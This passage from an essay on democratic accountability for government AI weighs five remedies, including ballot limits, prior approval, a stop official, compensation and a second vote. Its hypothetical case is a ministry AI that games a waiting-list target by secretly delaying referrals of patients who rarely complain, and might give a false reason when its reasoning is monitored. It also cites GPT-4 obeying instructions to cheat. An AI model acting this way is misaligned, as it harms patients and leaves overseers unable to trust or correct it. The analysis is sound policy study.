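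"Halve waiting lists within two years" is intelligible, but it gives an agency a target without telling it what to protect on the way. The requirement to give true reasons is more useful, because no ministry could have published the system's reason for delaying a referral. But that reason is hard to get out of the system. Caputo hopes that researchers who inspect a model's internal workings, or monitor the reasoning it writes out, will eventually offer more assurance than anyone has about human officials. That may happen, but a system that hid its method from the doctors might also write out a more respectable reason than the real one.

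Bureaucracy has another protection that the defender's comparison leaves out. A minister who wanted to hold back sick people's referrals by hand would have needed hundreds of clerks, and some would have refused or called a newspaper. Lazar counts this potential resistance among the limits on power that matter most when formal procedures fail. In the die-rolling experiments, people disobeyed instructions to cheat far more often than GPT-4 did. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI loses those potential objectors, so it may need stronger formal checks just to stay as accountable as it was.

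### Repairs and what they cost

A government that wanted to keep using AI under a popular mandate could change the vote, how officials supervise the system, or what happens after harm. The table compares five repairs.

| Repair | Likely effect on the delayed referrals | Main cost | Premise it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on means in the ballot question | Prevents them if the limit is well chosen | Rules out some good methods | The first, by extending what voters authorised |
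| Approval of methods before use | Prevents them if the system reveals its method | Slower progress towards the target | The second |
| A named official who can stop the system | Shortens them once somebody notices | Some needless stoppages | The second |
| Guaranteed compensation | Does not prevent them, but repairs part of the harm | Public money | Part of the second |
| Later review by voters | Ends them if the facts are public by then | Delay and political uncertainty | The first, by letting voters withdraw approval |

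Limits in the ballot question work best if they are general, because nobody would have thought to forbid delaying the referrals of patients who don't complain. The question could have counted waiting time from the day a family doctor sends a referral, which alone would have made the scheme pointless. It could also have said that only doctors may decide how urgent a case is. Abiri would go further and have the public help draft principles that developers must use in training AI systems, though he concedes that individual decisions would still be opaque. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, want communities to have standing to refuse algorithmic power as well as consent to it, which might let one region keep its own booking staff.

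Such limits give parliament something definite to judge the answers by, though they don't give anyone the job of answering. They can also be too inflexible. A humane-sounding promise that no patient will wait longer than before would stop a hospital from moving a man with a sore knee back a week to make room for a woman with a tumour. Voters who approve a rule like that may have to live with it until the next referendum.

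Approval in advance completes the chain of authorisation, because a person with authority has then chosen the method. But it can be very slow. If the system proposed one method at a time and each took six weeks to review, officials could approve only 17 in two years. They could save time by approving kinds of method rather than individual ones, and by following Caputo's suggestion of requiring human sign-off for very large changes. Scott Timcke (2025), who studies the politics of technology, warns that people faced with rapid requests for approval soon start to approve everything. A hospital manager with ten thousand bookings to sign every Monday would face that risk. Approval also fails if the system proposes evening clinics but holds back referrals without disclosing it, because nobody has approved the second method.

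A named official with the power to stop the system gives the public someone to contact, and in the formal models that power closes one kind of gap. But without time, independent information and protection from a minister who likes the falling numbers, she is only there to take the blame. She will also sometimes stop a system that was doing no harm, and patients will wait longer as a result. Timcke adds that users should be able to interrupt such systems at any time and reverse what they have done, though stopping one in the middle of a task can be difficult. Staff could send two thousand missing referrals in an afternoon, but they could not undo the spread of a cancer during the months of delay.

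Guaranteed compensation does not by itself provide an explanation of the harm, and over time a ministry might treat the payments as a running cost of meeting its targets. The system chose patients who seldom complain, so the guarantee would be useful only if it reached people who do not apply for it. The ministry would have to search the referral records for them, which would also help it explain what happened.

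A later vote on whether to continue comes closest to combining Pitkin's two ideas, because the voters authorise the policy at the start and the government has to face them at the end. Christiano's theory also needs something like it, since people can only revise their aims once they have seen what pursuing them involves. The drawbacks include a second campaign and the risk that hospitals put off long-term plans until they know the result. A bigger problem is that the harmed patients could easily be outvoted. The 2,000 of them are 0.02 per cent of the ten million people who voted, while many more voters would have noticed that their own appointments came sooner. Australian and Dutch voters returned their governments to office after much of the harm in those countries had become public.

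The second vote lets the majority withdraw its approval, and it would be worth more if independent inspectors had to publish their findings beforehand, including what had happened to patients who never reached the list. Even then, a vote to carry on would not release the minister from answering to the patients, because a majority can't waive a minority's claim to an explanation.
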